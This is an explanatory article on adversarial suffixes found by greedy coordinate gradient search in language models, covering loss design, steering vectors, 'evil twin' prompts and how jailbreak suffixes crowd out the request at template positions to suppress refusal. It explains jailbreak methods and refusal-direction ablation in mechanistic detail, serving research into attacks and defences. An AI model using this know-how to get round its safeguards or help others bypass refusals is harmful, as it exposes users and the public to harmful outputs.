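# Adversarial token strings found by gradient search, and whether their effects carry from activations to behaviour

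## What does it mean for a string to change a model's activations or its behaviour?

An adversarial token string is a sequence of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, added to a prompt to change what the model does. People can write these strings by hand or find them with an automatic search, which usually produces strings that read as gibberish. Any such string changes the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while turning the prompt into an answer. It may also change the model's behaviour, meaning a property of the output text, such as its language or whether it complies with a request.

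Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method, and scored each candidate string by how probable it made a chosen opening phrase in the model's output. Later work kept the search but scored strings by their effect on the model's activations. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, looked for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, looked for strings that move activations out of the region where the model refuses.

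Suppose a user asks a chat model, in English, why leaves change colour in autumn, and somebody wants the answer in German. The obvious method is to add "please answer in German". The aim of the search is to find a string of about twenty tokens that has the same effect when it follows the question, but need not mean anything. (A string placed after the user's text is called a suffix, and one placed before it is called a prefix.) Akar (2026) tried this on several small open-weight models in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. The figures below are for one of those models, Google's Gemma-2-2B.

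### From the question to the answer

The software around the model first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one splits into several. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, which is large because it has to cover many languages. Each token has an embedding, a list of 2,304 numbers set during training and stored as a row in a table. The table holds 590 million of the model's 2.6 billion parameters.

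The embedding then passes through 26 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step through one layer, leaving out some normalisation, in a form equivalent to this:

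$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation for token position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. In these equations, each layer only adds to $h$, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever one layer adds will persist unless a later layer actively removes it. They also saw hints that some components do remove what earlier layers added.

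The attention term covers only positions 1 to $i$, so a suffix can change activations at its own positions and later ones, but not at the words of the question before it. Winninger and colleagues note that a search that scores activations therefore has to read them at the string or after it.

The tokens after the string are formatting. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page of software documentation, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like every causal language model. A fixed template has to mark where the user stops and the model starts. In Gemma's template, the user's text is followed by a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens a new turn, and the word "model". The template positions are the positions of the tokens after the user's text. Arditi and colleagues call these tokens "post-instruction tokens", and Akar calls them "filler tokens". They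 are the same for every prompt, but the activations there differ because attention carries in information from the question and the string. They also come directly before the answer, so they are a convenient place to measure activations.

At the last template position, the model converts the final vector into 256,128 scores, one per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next. Under greedy decoding, which several of these experiments use, it always picks the most probable token. Each token of the answer becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the opening has a large influence on the rest. Zou and colleagues built their method on this influence. They found that forcing the model to start with a few affirmative words was enough to make it continue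 in the same way.

Changing activations is easy, because any added token shifts the values at later positions. Shifting them in a chosen direction is harder. A prompt of 35 tokens produces about two million activation values over the 26 layers, but behaviour is measured much more coarsely. Akar counts an answer as German if a language-detection library labels it German and the text does not just repeat itself, which gives one yes or no per answer. With greedy decoding, the text cannot change unless some activation changes, but activations can change considerably without changing the most probable token at any step.

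### Scoring a string by its output

A search needs a loss, which is a single number that gets smaller as a candidate string gets closer to what the searcher wants. Zou and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen target phrase:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{target phrase} \mid \text{prompt with string})$$

The probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If a three-token phrase has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. As the product approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. For the German example, Akar used the target "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). A part of the loss that scores output this way is a behavioural term.

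Zou and colleagues target only the opening of an answer because a question usually has many acceptable answers, and a complete answer written for one question can't be reused as the target for another. They also warn against a target that is too short. If the loss rewards only the word "Sure", a string that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke" will score well without getting the original request answered. Even an output loss is thus a proxy for the behaviour, since a model can write the German phrase and then explain autumn leaves in English.

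The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that feeds into the loss, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that number went up slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates, but it requires the model's weights, which is one reason this research mostly uses open-weight models. Tokens can only be swapped whole, not changed slightly, so the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap. This estimate helps narrow the search, because a twenty-token suffix in Gemma's vocabulary allows about 5.1 million single-token swaps. GCG uses it to shortlist a few hundred swaps, then measures the actual loss for each.

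### Steering vectors

To score a string by its activations, the searcher has to know which activations go with German. The usual answer is a steering vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) states the standard recipe. Collect a set $P$ of texts that have the wanted property and a set $N$ of texts that lack it, run the model on all of them, and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

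During generation, the experimenter replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the property. Suppose activations had only two numbers each. If the German texts averaged (3, 1) and the English ones (1, 1), the vector would be their difference, (2, 0), and adding it with $\alpha = 2$ would turn an activation of (0.5, 4) into (4.5, 4). The second number doesn't change because both sets have the same average there. The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space.

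Language is a popular test case for steering. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages activations over all token positions of texts in two languages and uses the difference as a vector to switch a model from one language to the other. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) does much the same with pairs such as Dutch and English, and reports that steering succeeded at only 20 to 40 per cent of layers on average, so the result depends a good deal on the layer where one adds the vector. It also depends on the strength $\alpha$, but values of $\alpha$ from different papers are hard to compare because the vectors have different lengths.

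This method captures every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. *AutoLexSteer* lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format among the unwanted differences that can affect the vector. If the German texts were all recipes and the English ones all news reports, the vector would partly represent cooking. Akar addresses this by pairing each German question and answer with its English counterpart, which holds the topic constant, though the two versions can still differ in length.

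The refusal direction is constructed in the same way, but for a different property. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the difference between the two sets' average activations at each layer and template position, and kept the vector that worked best on held-out examples. When they added this vector to the activations, models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction from the activations, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The pattern held in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal.

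Steering requires editing the model's internals at every step of generation, which someone who can only type into a chat window cannot do. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts steering with its own approach of finding inputs that produce the desired internal state. Steering vectors can also push activations to values that the model would not reach on ordinary text, which Winninger and colleagues count against them. A string is limited to activations that some sequence of tokens can produce, so there may be no string that fully matches a given steering vector.

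### Scoring a string by its activations

Given a steering vector, the German search can use a loss that doesn't depend on the model's output. Akar runs the plain English question through the model, adds $\alpha v$ at the template positions in four layers, and records the resulting activations as the target. The search then looks for a suffix that brings the activations at the same positions close to this target without the vector. The loss is the sum of the squared differences. Akar uses the template positions because the template stays the same across prompts and runs, unlike the tokens of an answer. Although the vector comes from activations near the end of finished answers, Akar tested directly whether it has a useful effect before an answer begins and found that it does for most prompts.

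A loss of this kind, with no behavioural term, is an activation-only objective. In Gemma-2-2B the highest of the four layers is layer 22 of 26, so the loss includes nothing from the last few layers, no token probabilities and no German text. Thompson and colleagues see the two kinds of search as closely related problems that differ mainly in whether the target is in the output or inside the model. They are much alike as optimisation problems, but success on the output loss means, by construction, that the model has become more likely to start its answer in German, while success on the activation-only objective means only that some vectors in the middle of the network have moved. Someone still has to generate the answer and check it to find out whether the behaviour changed.

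### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers on these strings use the word "transfer" for several things. Cross-prompt transfer means that a string found on the question about leaves also works on a question about train tickets. Researchers often encourage this by optimising one string on many prompts at once, which produces a universal string. Cross-model transfer means that a string found on Gemma also works on another model, such as Alibaba's Qwen. The title of Zou and colleagues' paper refers to both kinds with the words "universal" and "transferable".

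Activation-to-behaviour transfer means that, for one prompt and one model, a string found with an activation-only objective also makes the model write German. This is hardly in question for a string found with an output loss, because that loss was already computed on the output. A string can show one of the three kinds of transfer without another. It might turn one answer into fluent German and do nothing for the next question, or it might shift the activations as intended on every question and leave all the answers in English.

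A string may fail to change the model's behaviour for two reasons. The search may not have found a string that brings the activations near the target, in which case the failure is little evidence about whether the target would have worked. Or the string may match the target well, but the model still answers in English rather than German. An experimenter who measures only the share of German answers can't distinguish these cases. They also need to know how close the activations came to the target and what the model writes when they add the steering vector directly to the activations.

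## How does greedy coordinate gradient search find a string?

GCG can miss strings that would have worked. Its procedure is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see where the search fails.

### Why gradient descent does not work on tokens

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute the gradient of a loss, move every adjustable number a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times. Tokens cannot be adjusted in small steps like this. A tokenizer gives each vocabulary entry an ID number, but tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not be similar, and there is no token between them.

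A token's embedding is a list of real numbers, so we can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it. But a small step away from the embedding almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token.

GCG therefore computes the gradient but does not follow it. It first writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token that has a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain why this helps. Looking up a row in the embedding table is not a differentiable operation, but multiplying the one-hot vector by the table produces the same row and is differentiable. One backward pass then gives, for each position in the string, one number for every token in the vocabulary. For a token $v$, that number is $g \cdot E_v$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position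 and $E_v$ is the embedding of $v$. Subtracting the number for the current token $u$ gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if $v$ replaced $u$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g \cdot (E_v - E_u)$$

The estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new and old embeddings. This first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps the same slope all the way from the old embedding to the new one. Since $g \cdot E_u$ is the same for every candidate at a position, ranking tokens by $g \cdot E_v$ gives the same order as ranking them by the estimated change. For a twenty-token suffix, one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the change in loss for all 5.1 million single-token swaps.

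### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues repeat the following step a fixed number of times:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the current string, compute the loss, and run a backward pass to get the gradient for every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient (the "top-k").
3. Make a batch of candidate strings. Each one is a copy of the current string with a random token from the shortlist at one random position.
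4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current string.

The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking further ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. Akar shortlists 256 tokens per position and tests 512 candidates per step, starting from a string that repeats the letter x. With twenty positions, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps, so each step tests a random tenth of them.

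A very small example shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose the string is a single token, embeddings have only two numbers, and the model computes its activation by adding (0, 1) to the embedding. The target activation is (2, 0) and the loss is the squared distance to it. The current token, A, has the embedding (0, 0), so the activation is (0, 1) and the loss is 2² + 1² = 5. The gradient at this point is (−4, 2), which means that the loss falls if the first number goes up and rises if the second one does. The vocabulary has three other tokens:

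| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, −1) | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| C | (4, −1) | −18 | −13 | 4 |
| D | (2, 1) | −6 | −1 | 4 |

C has the lowest estimated loss by a wide margin, but the forward passes show that B has the lowest actual loss. The estimated losses are all negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. This happens because the real slope flattens as the activation approaches the target, and C overshoots the target. In this example, the estimate's error equals the squared length of the jump from the old embedding to the new one: 2 for B, 17 for C and 5 for D. A real model has many layers between the embedding and the loss, so the error has no such simple formula, but the estimate still becomes less reliable as the jump gets longer.

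Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks swaps in Gemma-2-2B. Their loss was based on the activation of one feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally representing one concept. For 50 such features, they took strings from earlier GCG runs, drew new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, and measured which swaps helped. A swap near the top of the ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew tokens from the model's own next-token predictions instead, they found many useful swaps with poor gradients. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to any single swap, but GCG still works because it tests hundreds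 of swaps per step and needs only one that helps.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The first-order estimate comes from work on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool a network that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. The method looked for the letter change with the largest estimated increase in the network's loss on the correct topic. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" moved an article about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World", at 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95 per cent. HotFlip estimates the effects of all possible letter changes with one forward and one backward pass, instead of running a forward pass for each change. To find several changes that work well together, it uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step (ten in these experiments) rather than only the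 best one.

HotFlip chooses its changes by the estimate alone. In the example above, a search for the lowest loss that did the same would choose C and end up with a loss of 4 instead of 1. AutoPrompt (Shin and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to prompts for language models, but it also measures the loss of its candidates. According to Zou and colleagues, the main difference between AutoPrompt and GCG (2023) is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions.

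This difference had a large effect on how often each method made the chat model Vicuna output a given string exactly. GCG succeeded with 88 per cent of 100 strings, and AutoPrompt with 25 per cent. GCG also did much better when both methods used the same number of forward passes per step. A likely reason is that the position AutoPrompt picks may already hold a good token, in which case the whole batch of candidates is wasted.

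### What a run costs

Akar runs 250 steps with 512 candidates each, so it evaluates the loss 128,000 times for one twenty-token string. Each evaluation is a forward pass through the model, and these passes make up by far the largest part of the computation. Measuring every single-token swap would take 5.1 million evaluations for one step, forty times as many as the whole run.

It is also a tiny sample of the possible strings. With 256,128 choices at each of twenty positions, there are about 10<sup>108</sup> of them. Trying every string is still feasible when the string is only one token long. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in Gemma's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. Two tokens already allow about 66 billion combinations, and they switched to GCG for strings of two or more tokens.

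Akar searches for a separate suffix for each of 30 test questions, so measuring one success rate takes 3.8 million evaluations. A search for a universal string adds up the losses and gradients of all the training prompts, so every candidate needs a forward pass for each prompt. A run on 20 prompts takes about 2.6 million passes. This much computation helps explain why most of the evidence comes from small models and a few dozen prompts.

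Using more computation in a single run does not necessarily help much. Akar tracked the loss of a universal German string over 250 steps and found that it changed little after the first 100. Akar also tried suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and settled on 20, because longer ones took more time for very little gain.

### Seeds, local minima and loops

GCG picks positions and replacement tokens at random, so two runs will usually differ unless they share a random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Akar noticed that results varied between runs, repeated some of the German searches with five seeds, and used a single fixed seed for most of the other experiments. Fixing the seed makes those experiments reproducible, but a search that failed on a prompt might have succeeded with a different seed.

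Cardoso and colleagues measured the variation more directly by running GCG three times from each of two starting strings on 50 features, most of them hard to activate. The median gap between runs from the same starting string was 20 per cent of the feature's highest activation on a large collection of ordinary text. Starting from a string written by a language model did better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found a larger difference in *Prompts have evil twins*, where they searched for strings that would have the same effect as an ordinary prompt. Starting from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens in about 90 per cent of cases.

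We would expect both results from a search that gets stuck in local minima. A string is at a local minimum if no single swap lowers the loss, even though changing two or more tokens together would. For example, a two-token German word might lower the loss a lot, while either half of it, next to the tokens already there, raises it. GCG changes one token at a time, so it could reach the whole word only by passing through a string with a higher loss.

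GCG as Zou and colleagues wrote it can move to a worse string, because it takes the best candidate in the batch without comparing it to the current string. This sometimes gets the search out of a local minimum, but it can also make the search repeat the same strings. In the small example, suppose the shortlist has room for two tokens. After the first step the current token is B, with a loss of 1, and the gradient there is (−2, 0), which puts C and D on the shortlist. Both have a loss of 4, but the search has to take one of them. From either C or D, the best swap on the next shortlist is B, so the search returns to B and the cycle repeats.

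Christian and colleagues found that the original GCG was prone to such self-loops on strings of two to five tokens, so they adopted changes from a later variant, Faster-GCG. Short strings would be most prone to self-loops because they have fewer possible swaps. With Akar's settings, the shortlists for a two-token string hold 512 swaps, so a batch of 512 random candidates has a more than 60% chance of including any particular swap, such as the one that undoes the previous step. For a twenty-token string the chance is about 10%, so the search will usually choose a different swap.

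### Does the string survive as text?

The search works with token numbers, but a user types text. Turning the numbers into text and tokenizing that text does not always give the same numbers. If the search puts a token for "sun" directly before one for "flower", the tokenizer may encode the two as the single token "sunflower". The string is then one token shorter, and its activations and loss are no longer the ones the search measured.

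Spaces cause similar problems. Gemma's vocabulary has separate tokens for "love" with and without a space in front, and a reward model that Christian and colleagues studied gave them slightly different scores, 4.34 and 4.31. Christian and colleagues also warn that some of the strings they print may not exactly match the tokens the search found, because of how the typesetting handles spaces and non-Latin characters.

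A careful implementation therefore turns each candidate into text, tokenizes it again, and discards it if its token numbers have changed. Checking the whole prompt is safer than checking the string alone, because the first token of a suffix can also merge with the end of the question. Without this check, a result still holds for an experimenter who feeds token numbers directly to the model, but someone who pastes the string into a chat window may get a different answer.

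### Optimising between the tokens

The alternative to GCG is to use gradient descent and convert the result to tokens later, or not at all. A soft string is a sequence of embedding vectors that the optimiser can place anywhere in the space. Akar uses Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, to fit soft strings to the same activation targets as the token strings. In the small example, a soft string would move to (2, −1), where the loss is 0, while the best real token has a loss of 1.

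This makes soft strings a useful diagnostic. If even a soft string cannot get near a target, a better search over tokens is unlikely to do so. If a soft string gets close and GCG does not, then either no sequence of tokens comes close or GCG has failed to find one. But a soft string is not much use as an attack or prompt, because a chat window accepts only text. Token strings are also easier for people to inspect and can be entered into other models, which is why Melamed and colleagues prefer them.

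Each vector in a soft string can be rounded to the nearest token embedding, but two tokens with similar embeddings may still have rather different effects many layers later. PEZ, a method that Wen and colleagues published in 2023, rounds during the search instead of only at the end. At each step, it rounds a copy of the soft string to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient for that copy, and uses the gradient to update the unrounded string. With a step size of 0.1, the vector in the small example moves from (0, 0) to (0.4, −0.2), which is still closest to token A, and then to (0.8, −0.4), which is closest to B. Small steps can add up until a token changes, which is not possible in GCG.

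The better method depends on the task. In Zou and colleagues' test with 100 target strings, GCG produced 88 exact matches and PEZ produced none. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *GPT, But Backwards*. They fed random strings of up to ten tokens to a small language model trained on children's stories, recorded the scores it gave to every possible next token, and tried to recover each string from those scores. GCG recovered the exact string in 11.8 per cent of cases, PEZ in 14.1 per cent, and plain gradient descent on the embeddings in 24.6 per cent.

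The paper's own method, SODA, reached 79.5 per cent. It gives every vocabulary token an adjustable weight at each position, feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings, and restarts occasionally to escape local minima. Given only the output text, all the methods did badly, with GCG (1.7 per cent) slightly ahead of PEZ (0.9 per cent).

Recovering one particular string is a much stricter test than finding any string that works, so these figures do not mean that GCG generally fails nine times out of ten. But a string with zero loss existed in every case, and GCG usually did not find it. GCG's failure to match a set of target activations therefore does not show that no string can match them.

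### Changing the loss

The five steps of GCG work with any loss that gives one number for each candidate and has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so researchers have replaced the loss and kept the rest. Melamed and colleagues take 100 answers that a model gave to an ordinary prompt and search for a string that makes the same answers likely. Christian and colleagues search for the answers that get the highest and lowest scores from a reward model, which developers train to rate answers roughly as people would. Akar used the activation-only loss with the unchanged search from nanoGCG, an open-source implementation that Christian and colleagues also used.

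The search needs a gradient, which rules out some obvious objectives. Akar's yes-or-no test for German, for example, needs a finished answer, and because that answer is a series of discrete token choices, no gradient passes back through it to the string. The test also would not help much in choosing between candidates, since at the start of a run nearly all 512 would probably get an English answer and tie. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, get around the missing gradient by scoring sampled answers and using the scores to weight the gradients of the answers' probabilities, which requires generating new answers at every step.

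## Why do the strings look like gibberish, and what do they do inside the model?

A typical GCG string mixes word fragments, stray punctuation and pieces of several scripts. The search doesn't discourage this because its loss scores the model's output or activations and has no term for readability. Replacing an English word with half a Russian one is therefore an improvement if it lowers the loss.

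Changing one token at a time also makes readable strings hard to reach. "Please answer in German" and "Write your reply auf Deutsch" are both readable, but most of the strings between them are not. If one of those unreadable strings has a low loss, the search may stop there instead of continuing to the readable one.

There are also far more unreadable strings than readable ones. If 100 of Gemma's 256,128 tokens would continue the text readably at each of twenty positions, then 10<sup>40</sup> of the about 10<sup>108</sup> possible strings are readable. Even if a readable string were a billion times more likely to work than an unreadable one, nearly all the working strings could still be gibberish. This argument assumes that some small share of gibberish strings work, which is not obvious, since they mean nothing to a human reader.

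### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues tested how well gibberish can stand in for a natural prompt. They had the chat model Vicuna-7B answer an ordinary prompt $p^*$ 100 times, then used GCG to find another prompt $p$ that made the same answers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ as probable as possible. They measured the remaining gap with an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

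$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\Big]$$

The true divergence is 0 if the two prompts give every answer the same probability. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 answers and asked it to guess the prompt. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string of fragments ending in a misspelled word, with a divergence of 4.4. With natural logarithms, a typical answer is about 80 times less probable under the gibberish than under the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the gibberish lowers the probability of each token by an average of about 4 per cent, and GPT-4's question lowers it by about 15 per cent.

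Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original prompt than the guess itself in 92 per cent of cases. A search that started from arbitrary tokens did so in only 54 per cent. These results show that a model can respond to an unreadable string much as it responds to a specific English instruction. They don't show that gibberish beats the best readable paraphrase, because GPT-4 wrote its guesses without feedback from the loss.

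Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable by adding a fluency penalty, which raises the loss when the model assigns the string a low probability. The resulting strings had fewer odd tokens, but the search without the penalty got closer to the original on 70 per cent of prompts. In another test, they banned about 15,000 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens, keeping only those that appear in a sample of English text. This removed many of the special characters and made no significant difference to the fit. The strange characters are therefore not essential, but banning them does not produce sentences. The ban reduces the number of possible twenty-token strings from about 10<sup>90</sup> to about 10<sup>85</sup>, and almost all of those are still gibberish.

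### What the strings are made of

Many twins contain words related to the original prompt. Some of these could be left over from GPT-4's guess, but Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) also found related words in strings optimised from arbitrary starting tokens (*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*). A twin of a request for the web address of a book recommendation site contained "books", "gateway" and "URL". Melamed and colleagues studied such strings in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and in a small model they trained on children's stories. The small model has one token per word, so its twins consist of whole words and are easier to interpret.

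To find out which tokens matter, the researchers deleted each one in turn and measured how far the output distribution moved. One token usually had a much larger effect than the rest, and most had very little. In the base models, which have had no chat training, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, and next most often a noun. In the children's-story model, deleting the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." moved the output by 14.8, and deleting "Tom" moved it by 7.7. In the twin, deleting the full stop moved the output by 16.2, and deleting the next most influential word moved it by only 2.8. The researchers attribute the influence of punctuation to its usual position at the end of the prompt, directly before the text that the model generates. Natural prompts rely on punctuation and nouns in much the same way as gibberish ones.

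Results in the earlier twins paper seem to conflict with the later study's findings on the less influential tokens. The researchers expected to find a few important words among filler that they could safely replace. They replaced each of the first six tokens with an "unknown" token, and the output generally changed more for the twins than for the natural prompts. But that test left out the end of most prompts, where the later study found the most influential token, and replacing a token with an unknown one may disturb a model more than deleting it. A single token may dominate in both kinds of prompt, with the remaining tokens mattering somewhat more in the twins.

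How much word order matters depends on the model. In the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens of a natural prompt almost always changed the output more than shuffling its twin did, as if the twin worked more like a list of words than a sentence. In Vicuna there was no clear difference, and in Mistral-7B shuffling the twin usually changed the output more.

Twins also use rarer tokens than natural prompts do. The 2025 study could check this for two models whose training text was available, its own children's-story model and Pythia-1.4B. It used normalised entropy, which is 1 when every token appears equally often, to measure how evenly the prompts used their tokens. Natural prompts scored 0.71 and twins 0.90 for the children's-story model, compared with 0.80 and 0.93 for Pythia. The researchers suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give these tokens a stronger signal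 in the search. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones.

### Different activations, similar output

A twin and its original produce similar text, but their activations are easy to tell apart. Melamed and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear classifier on only the few values whose averages differed most between natural and optimised prompts. The classifier was highly accurate at many layers and in many models. The same procedure did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts, or from randomly generated ones. The result for random prompts is surprising because they are gibberish too. If it holds up, the classifier is detecting something more specific than whether a prompt is gibberish.

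The researchers then set these distinguishing numbers to zero to see whether the optimised twins depended on them. They expected this to disrupt the twins more than the natural prompts, but at most layers the effect on the model's ten most probable next tokens was about the same for both. The numbers that best identify a twin are therefore not a mechanism used only by twins.

They also compared the prompts layer by layer, converting the last token's activation after each layer directly into next-token probabilities and skipping the remaining layers. In the chat-trained models, the probabilities for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged through the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, they differed more in the early layers but also converged at the end.

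Two prompts can lead to nearly the same output even when their activations in the middle of the network don't match. A search that scores strings by how closely those activations match a target may therefore reject strings that would have produced the right behaviour.

### How refusal-breaking suffixes act on the template

Researchers have traced the internal effects in more detail for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma-2-2B. Each run used an output loss to find a suffix that would make the model begin an affirmative answer to one harmful request. They then combined the suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and a trained classifier graded the answers.

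To trace how a suffix's effect reaches the answer, researchers took 1,000 successful prompts and stopped one group of later positions at a time from attending to the suffix. The attack almost always failed when they did this to the template positions, but only occasionally when they did it to the opening words of the answer.

The template positions do more than determine whether the answer begins with "Sure". When the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the answer themselves and blocked the same attention again, more than 60 per cent of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. Writing the opening in advance also worked better with these suffixes than with a meaningless one. The suffixes were therefore doing more than producing the opening, which was all the search had rewarded.

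The researchers also tested the route in the other direction, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same harmful request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. While the model processed the failed prompt, the researchers replaced its attention outputs at the template positions with those from the successful prompt. In most cases the model then complied. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only internal values and left the prompt's tokens the same.

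To measure how much a suffix contributes at these positions, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. In each layer, attention adds a vector $Y$ to the activation at the last template position. This vector is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If $Y_S$ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

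Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the harmful request (0, 1) and all other tokens (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix has a dominance of 14/20, or 0.7, the request 0.1 and the rest 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, but a score can be negative if its contribution points against the total.

When a row of exclamation marks followed one harmful request, the suffix contributed little. With a GCG suffix, the request's contribution began to shrink after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. The researchers then used 30 harmful requests to compare GCG suffixes with other types, including random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, and a handwritten instruction that pressed the model to cooperate. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other type, and the request's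 contribution was unusually small.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to succeed on other requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance at layer 20 and the share of requests on which it worked was 0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), a moderate relationship that leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. The trend also appeared when the researchers kept only cases in which Gemma had refused. Dominance varied among these cases even though the outcome was the same, so a suffix can have a large effect at the template positions without changing the behaviour.

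The researchers also took the contributions from the user's text to the template positions and reduced the 1 per cent with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. On a set of 1,500 attack prompts, the success rate in Gemma fell from 60 to 9 per cent. It fell to 16 per cent in a Qwen model and 24 per cent in a Llama model. Performance on two general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points. So these attacks work partly through attention to the template positions. But the dominance score measures only how much the suffix adds to the total, not what that addition represents.

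### Refusal and perceived harm

Arditi and colleagues used their refusal direction to examine what changes at the last position. They found one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful requests. For comparison, they also ran the requests with no suffix and with random suffixes of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last position and the refusal direction, which is high when the two point the same way. The similarity was high with no suffix and stayed high with random suffixes, but it dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

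Arditi and colleagues traced part of this drop to eight attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part. These heads normally contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, they attended less to the request and more to the suffix, and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' later finding that the suffix crowds out the request. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, and they present the analysis as preliminary.

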